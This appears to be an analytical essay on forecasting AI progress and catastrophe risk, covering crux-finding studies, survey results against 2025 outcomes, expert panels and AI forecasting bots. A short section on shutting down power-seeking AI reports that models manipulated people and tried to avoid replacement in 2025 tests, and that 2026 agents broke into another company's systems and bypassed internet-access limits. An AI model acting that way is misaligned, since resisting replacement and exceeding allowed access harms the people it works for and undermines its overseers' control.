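Suppose you put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. You think there is a 20% chance of some warning signal by 2030, and the signal would raise your estimate to 30%. As with Carlsmith's revision, your possible later estimates must average out at your present one, so if the signal doesn't appear, your estimate should be

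(10% − 0.2 × 30%) / 0.8 = 5%.

The question is valuable because its answer would change your estimate. The estimate has a 20% chance of rising by 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%, and an 80% chance of falling by 5 points, to 5%, so it moves by 8 points on average.

The institute's measure, the value of information, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of percentage points. It is the expected improvement in your logarithmic score on the catastrophe question from learning whether the signal appears, which is 0.044 in the example. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would improve your expected score by 0.325, the most that any information could, so the signal provides about 14% of the maximum improvement.

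A dramatic but unlikely event is a less useful signal. If an event would raise your estimate from 10% to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening, its value as a signal is less than 6% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately.

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Forecasters spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four. At least half the people in each group had a question worth at least 5–10% as much as the oracle's answer. For example, a concerned participant whose estimate is 25% might find a question with a 20% chance of resolving Yes. A Yes would lower their estimate to about 6%, and a No would raise it to about 30%.

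### What would change their minds

The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about whether alignment research was succeeding, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power harmfully. Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes, although people often discuss them.

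One question that mattered to both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years of progress produced no such finding. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

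The sceptics' very low estimates were part of the difficulty. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, because their average later estimate would then exceed 0.1%.

Another obstacle is that if two people agree on how likely a signal is, they can't expect it to bring their estimates closer, at least in percentage points. Averaged over whether the signal appears, each person's later estimate equals their present one, so the average gap can't shrink. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the signal is.

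Suppose a concerned person puts the long-run risk from AI at 20% and thinks a dangerous demonstration is 60% likely. They would raise their risk estimate to 28% if it happened and lower it to 8% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks the demonstration is 10% likely would move to 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap between them, now 19 points, would grow to 22.5 after a demonstration and shrink to 7.5 without one. If the true chance of a demonstration is 35%, halfway between their forecasts, the average gap falls to about 13 points. In the 2022 tournament, however, the most and least worried participants made very similar short-run forecasts, so they had little of the short-run disagreement that narrows the average gap in this example.

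People also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. This is sensible if the peers would change their minds only because of new evidence, but less helpful if everyone is waiting to see what everyone else thinks.

### A disagreement about this century

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The median probability that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

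Because the longer period and the broader outcomes were introduced together, it isn't clear how much each contributed. But answers to a separate question suggest that the broader outcomes can't explain everything. That question used a looser definition of catastrophe, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median probability was still 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics.

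Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected powerful AI. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One commenter thought this might simply come with their position, since anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied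 that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against its argument.

That reply is less convincing because the institute chose the sceptics for their low estimates instead of sampling good forecasters at random. Samotsvety's forecasters would not have qualified because their estimates were too high.

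### Letting experts choose the questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute also tried to get better questions by interviewing experts. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom were worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee estimated the chance of extinction by AI by 2100, then named an event, often around 2030, that would raise it. The interviewee then assumed that this event had happened and looked for a later one that would raise the estimate further. The result was a "conditional tree", a chain of warning signs with a probability at each step.

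Experts could leave the resolution criteria to staff. An interviewee might describe AI locking people out of control of their own lives, and staff would turn this into measurable conditions, such as AI systems stopping at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election. The study produced 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the institute then chose a smaller set for closer study.

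The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving around 2030, the experts' questions were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' questions. This supports Wentworth's complaint that the platforms lacked questions useful for deciding what to do. About 7% of the topic labels on the platforms' AI questions concerned actual harms, compared with 20% for the experts' questions.

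The "nine times" figure depends on very few people. The top question for 2030, about AI locking people out of voting, travel, money or housing, scored 3.6% of the maximum. One superforecaster produced most of that score by giving the event a 0.5% chance and saying it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10%. Without that person, the average falls to about 0.5%, which is still higher than the 0.28% for the best platform question, about OpenAI announcing a solution to superintelligence alignment.

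The comparison also used only sceptics as judges, who had already taken part in the adversarial collaboration. Concerned experts rated fewer of the platform questions. They ranked one of those questions, about AI matching human intelligence by 2040, third out of the 13 they saw.

Among experts, the highest-scoring question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070, with almost 15% of the maximum score. Among superforecasters it scored only 0.4% of the maximum, and a Yes would on average have made them slightly less worried. They may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI in 2070 would probably have no AGI at all.

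The experts' ratings averaged 0.6% of the maximum for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for those resolving later. If the experts are right about the risk, most of the useful evidence may arrive after the decisions that depend on it have been made.

### Shutting down an AI that seeks power

The institute put some of these questions on public platforms. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* series, which opened in August 2024, pairs the extinction question with four of the warning signs. One sign from the study also became a Manifold market, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down …?*, about AI that displays power-seeking behaviour. The market had eight traders and a price of 66%. In the original study, superforecasters gave the event a 38% chance on average, and concerned experts gave it 54%.

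The answer is Yes if credible sources report that developers tried to "disable or destroy" their own AI system, which cost at least $5 million, after it autonomously displayed any of the listed behaviours. These include "opening or taking control of a bank account or crypto wallet", manipulating people, acquiring a lot of computing power, interfering with weapons, copying itself, evading its developers' control, and "engaging in hacking/cyber attacks".

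AI systems have already met the clause about behaviour. In staged tests in 2025, some models tried to manipulate people or avoid being replaced, and the question's rules don't exclude tests. In 2026, agents broke into another company's systems and bypassed limits on their internet access. The most advanced models also cost far more than $5 million.

The clause about disabling or destroying the system is harder to satisfy. Developers released models that had misbehaved in the 2025 tests. After the incidents of 2026 they mostly paused training, which isn't an attempt to disable an AI if they intend to resume. The best case for a Yes is the training run that OpenAI stopped in September. If the company permanently abandoned that version of the model, a moderator could reasonably decide that it satisfies the clause.

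The question could resolve positively even more easily because its title requires a shutdown "due to" power-seeking, while its rules only require one "after" it. Taken literally, the rules would count a model that once tried to hack something in a test and was routinely retired three years later. A sensible moderator would probably insist on the causal link in the title. Even so, a forecast of 66% looks low for an event that has 24 years left to happen and needs only one developer to switch off one misbehaving model.

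But the more likely a Yes becomes, the less anyone can learn from it. The superforecasters said that a Yes would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 2.4 on average. If someone now thinks a Yes is 95% likely, and their probabilities are consistent, a Yes can multiply their estimate by at most about 1.05 (1 / 0.95). Rosenberg and colleagues had also warned that people who expect AI to be dangerous may imagine an alarming Yes, while sceptics imagine one that meets the criteria only on a technicality.

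### Whether forecasting earns its funding

In 2026 a post on the EA Forum questioned how much money funders were giving to forecasting. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, defended the work in the comments. A critic there thought the defence was "mostly empty" without its arguments about AI, and that forecasting should therefore have to compete with other AI projects for money. The critic also thought it wasn't enough to say that forecasts had influenced policies or careers, because the influence might have been harmful. The critic didn't want to abolish forecasting research, which large organisations use alongside statistical models, but thought its association with online betting was hurting it.

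Rosenberg agreed that the institute should compete with other AI projects, since most of its money goes to work on AI. He compared it to organisations such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are real but spread thinly and hard to measure. He argued that governments and philanthropists will spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a small fraction of that on finding out whose expectations to trust. He also distinguished the institute's work from prediction markets, which are poor at showing what a policy would change and give traders a reason to withhold their arguments.

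He said the institute had advised AI companies and senior US national security officials, but most of the details were confidential. In one public example, forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years. Progress on those benchmarks also did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. According to Rosenberg, these findings helped persuade Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to offer grants for better benchmarks.

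This is evidence of influence, but the funder involved pays for the institute's own research and was already inclined to listen. It also doesn't show whether the influence did any good, which was the critic's question. Rosenberg accepted that public evidence was thin and that the institute mainly shows its case studies to its funders. The funders judge the value of those studies, and outsiders can't check their judgement.

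Rosenberg also acknowledged that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and he thought it would be much more useful to identify the people who hadn't. He hoped that AI would soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. That could particularly help the search for cruxes, because an AI can answer thousands of conditional questions that would bore human forecasters. Researchers would still have to wait until 2030 to see whether people change their minds as they said they would.

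## Forecasts checked within a year or two

Early one-year forecasts of AI progress were poor. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated scores on MATH.

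At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest, run by the organisation Sage, invited people to forecast the answers to eleven questions about the end of 2025. The questions covered benchmark scores, company revenue, public concern and the risk levels that OpenAI would report for its own models. This time the crowd was close on most benchmarks, but it predicted only about half the revenue that the companies earned.

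### The 2025 survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and the sample was far from random. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the respondents expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

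Metaculus asked its own users the same questions in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, but only 7 to 15 people had answered each one by early 2025.

| End of 2025 | Starting figure | Survey median | Metaculus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 = an expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 89% | 81% |
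| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 70% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 71% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 66% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $16.3bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | – | 0.6% |
| OpenAI reports at least Medium cybersecurity risk | Low | 60% | 85% | Yes |
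| At least Medium model autonomy risk | Low | 65% | Already Yes | Yes |
| At least High risk from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Medium | 30% | 25% | Yes |
| At least High persuasion risk | Medium | 40% | 52% | Annulled |

The survey's FrontierMath forecast, apparently its best, was accurate partly by luck. On 20 December, almost three weeks into the seven-week survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median of 40% fell between the two. If the survey had opened a month later, its FrontierMath forecast would probably have been about 50%.

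OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the December score doesn't measure quite what respondents were predicting. The final RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have beaten it.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is reasonably close to 80%. On revenue, only 58% did, so many people were too confident, and their forecasts were also too low.

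### Revenue and the wrong starting point

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and had done fine on OpenAI's risk levels, but had "completely bombed" the revenue question. She predicted about $17 billion, and the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. Most of the other respondents missed it too, which is evidently why she still placed third.

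She first thought she had misread the question, which was about annualised revenue. This is December's revenue times twelve, which in a fast-growing company is much more than the year's total. The three companies' total for 2025 was in fact close to $17 billion. But she then realised she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was already annualised, by a growth rate.

About half of Cotra's error came from an outdated starting figure. AI Digest's number for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and she remembered the three companies' combined revenue in the survey as about $4.5 billion. A friend of hers put it at about $6.4 billion at the end of the year. Her predicted growth of about 3.8 times would have given $24 billion from that higher base. The other half of the error came from underestimating growth, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

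The Cybench question had a similar problem. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The crowd's two largest underestimates were on the two questions where the organisers had supplied an outdated number. Many respondents seem to have trusted the supplied figure and extrapolated from it, as most people would in an eleven-question survey with no prize. Errors in the "current value" given in a forecasting question are likely to carry over into the answers.

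### Risk levels and capabilities

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, originally rated models from Low to Critical in four areas. The survey's median respondent thought the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings were more likely than not to rise. Both had risen by April 2025.

On the weapons question, a High rating meant that a model could help an expert develop a novel threat, or could give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known kind of weapon. Many respondents argued that models could not help develop truly novel threats, which Epoch AI thinks was right, but they paid too little attention to the second way to get a High rating. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting an embarrassing rating, and others had similarly argued that companies would hide good Cybench scores.

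It is less clear that the question should have counted. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025 with one that defined the weapons category differently. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that they couldn't resolve the question, but the final results count it as a Yes. This decision greatly affects how good the crowd looks at forecasting risk levels. If the weapons question had been left out, the crowd's median would have had an average Brier score of 0.14 on the two remaining risk questions. With it included, the average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

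Forecasters erred in both directions on benchmarks, but all three scored risk questions resolved Yes. The chance of that was only 12% if the forecasts were right and the questions independent (0.60 × 0.65 × 0.30), which is mild evidence that forecasters underestimated dangerous capabilities in particular. They overestimated public concern, expecting about three times as many Americans to name technology as the top problem as actually did.

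But a Preparedness rating is itself a capability measurement, based on OpenAI's judgement of what a model could help someone do. A model can be rated High without anyone being harmed. None of the eleven questions was about actual harm, so the survey can't show whether people who predict capabilities well also predict accidents or attacks well.

The results also did little to settle the longer-term argument about when AI will overtake people. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that because respondents were about right on benchmarks, the world would "naively" seem on track for their median date of 2030 for human-level AI. The group helped to write the survey and is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and humans lose control. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmarks than those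 who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. People can also agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, as two prominent forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, do.

### What 2026 has done to the forecasts so far

A second survey by AI Digest and the AI Futures Project closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI adds to what people can do ("uplift"). Nobody can score it before the end of December, but some of the people involved already think they were too cautious. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the project's staff expected.

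In January, Cotra published her own forecasts for 2026, including that the best model would reach a "time horizon" of 24 hours by the end of the year. METR, which she has since joined, defines this as the time a human expert needs for software tasks that a model completes half the time. The record in January was just under five hours. By early March, she thought her forecast was clearly too low, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) suggests.

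She had also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked them on 13 August, with help from two AI models:

- AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, both on the easier list. It had probably also made a passable visual novel.
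- It was unclear whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party without help, and no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.
- On the harder list, she counted only the mathematics paper as done, and only "in spirit". AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people who replied to her on X doubted that they could explain the results well enough to write the paper.

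One success out of five is the expected result when each task has a 20% chance, so the harder list alone wouldn't show that Cotra was too cautious. But more than four months of the year remained, and she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She didn't automatically raise her forecasts of more extreme events, such as a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research in 2026. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

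### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects such forecasts monthly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in June 2025. The panel surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Because the same people return, the institute can track changes in each person's forecasts as well as their accuracy.

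The first checks of the panel's forecasts have gone much as they did for the 2022 tournament. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The experts' median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, matching the median forecast for 2030.

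The miss is less dramatic when counted in problems. A commenter pointed out that the test had 15 problems, so 33% means five. The 14% forecast amounted to about two. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A few lucky solutions could change the score a lot.

In 2025 the panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). AI solved one in 2026. The panel had considered this more likely than not, but had still left a 40% chance that it wouldn't happen within fifteen years.

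In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at the stricter standard of 80% success. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

That survey also produced the panel's best-known numbers, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

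Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. With that assumption, the experts' forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without it, the probabilities are 40% and 60%, and the 50% mark is passed at around 2057. The forecasts also concern when more than half the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, so someone who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date than they would for the technology.

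An earlier question asked panelists to predict how many of them would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. It corrected its report after a reader objected, in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), that a predicted share of the vote isn't a probability of winning.

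The 2050 date is two decades later than Metaculus' median for its first general AI system. Much of the gap must come from the definitions, since passing four tests is far easier than outdoing strong professionals in every office job. But the experts' shorter-term forecasts also suggest that they expected a slowdown. A rise in the time horizon from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December implies a doubling about every seven months, which would take it past eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2028, which fits their other answer better.

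Superforecasters have also raised their forecasts of AI's importance more than experts have. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters in 2026 therefore expected about what experts had expected the year before, though both changes are small compared with the disagreement within each group.

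### Whether machines match the crowd

On ordinary questions that resolve within months, the best AI forecasters now perform about as well as the best people. The clearest evidence is a series of Metaculus tournaments in which ten paid professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros (0 = equal) |
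|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the last gap is far from statistically significant. Individual Pros still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot, but nine of the ten did so in spring. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found the bots ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small.

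ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark, gave a similar result in July. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had last answered in 2024, so the benchmark was comparing the AI systems with a statistical projection of the superforecasters' performance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

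Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and the systems receive the current market price with each of these. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price. No forecaster clearly beat it after a correction for the 527 tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that repeated the price would have outscored most of the field, so good results on these questions don't show that an AI could do without the crowd.

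The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem, and open competition partly avoids it. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the companies involved, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He still calls such contests closer to exhibition matches than strict tests.

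### What bots do to a community forecast

Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help. In the summer tournament, the team of ten scored −0.26 against the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The median can't correct for mediocre forecasts when they are the majority. Many questions about AI safety have so few forecasters that bots could easily outnumber them. Metaculus' question about what alignment experts will think in 2029 had 37 forecasters, so if bots counted toward the community prediction, 38 copies of one model could determine it.

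Metaculus leaves bots out of that figure by default, but this doesn't keep AI out of it. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis. If many of them consult the same few models, their mistakes will resemble one another. For n forecasters whose typical error is σ, and whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

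If 100 forecasters are each typically off by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, the errors nearly cancel out and the average is off by about 1 point. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is off by about 7 points, and another thousand forecasters would barely improve it. The number of forecasters shown beside a community prediction would then be a poor measure of how much independent thinking went into it.

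A shared error of this kind may already exist. Metaculus instructs its in-house bots to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for questions about elections and car sales, but the same habit led superforecasters to underestimate AI for several years. AI forecasters were also as wrong as people about the Millennium problems.

Bots could still be useful on questions that attract the fewest human forecasters, such as the unlikely branch of a conditional question. But their record so far comes mostly from questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Researchers still have to find out how far that success extends to other tasks, and Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among them.
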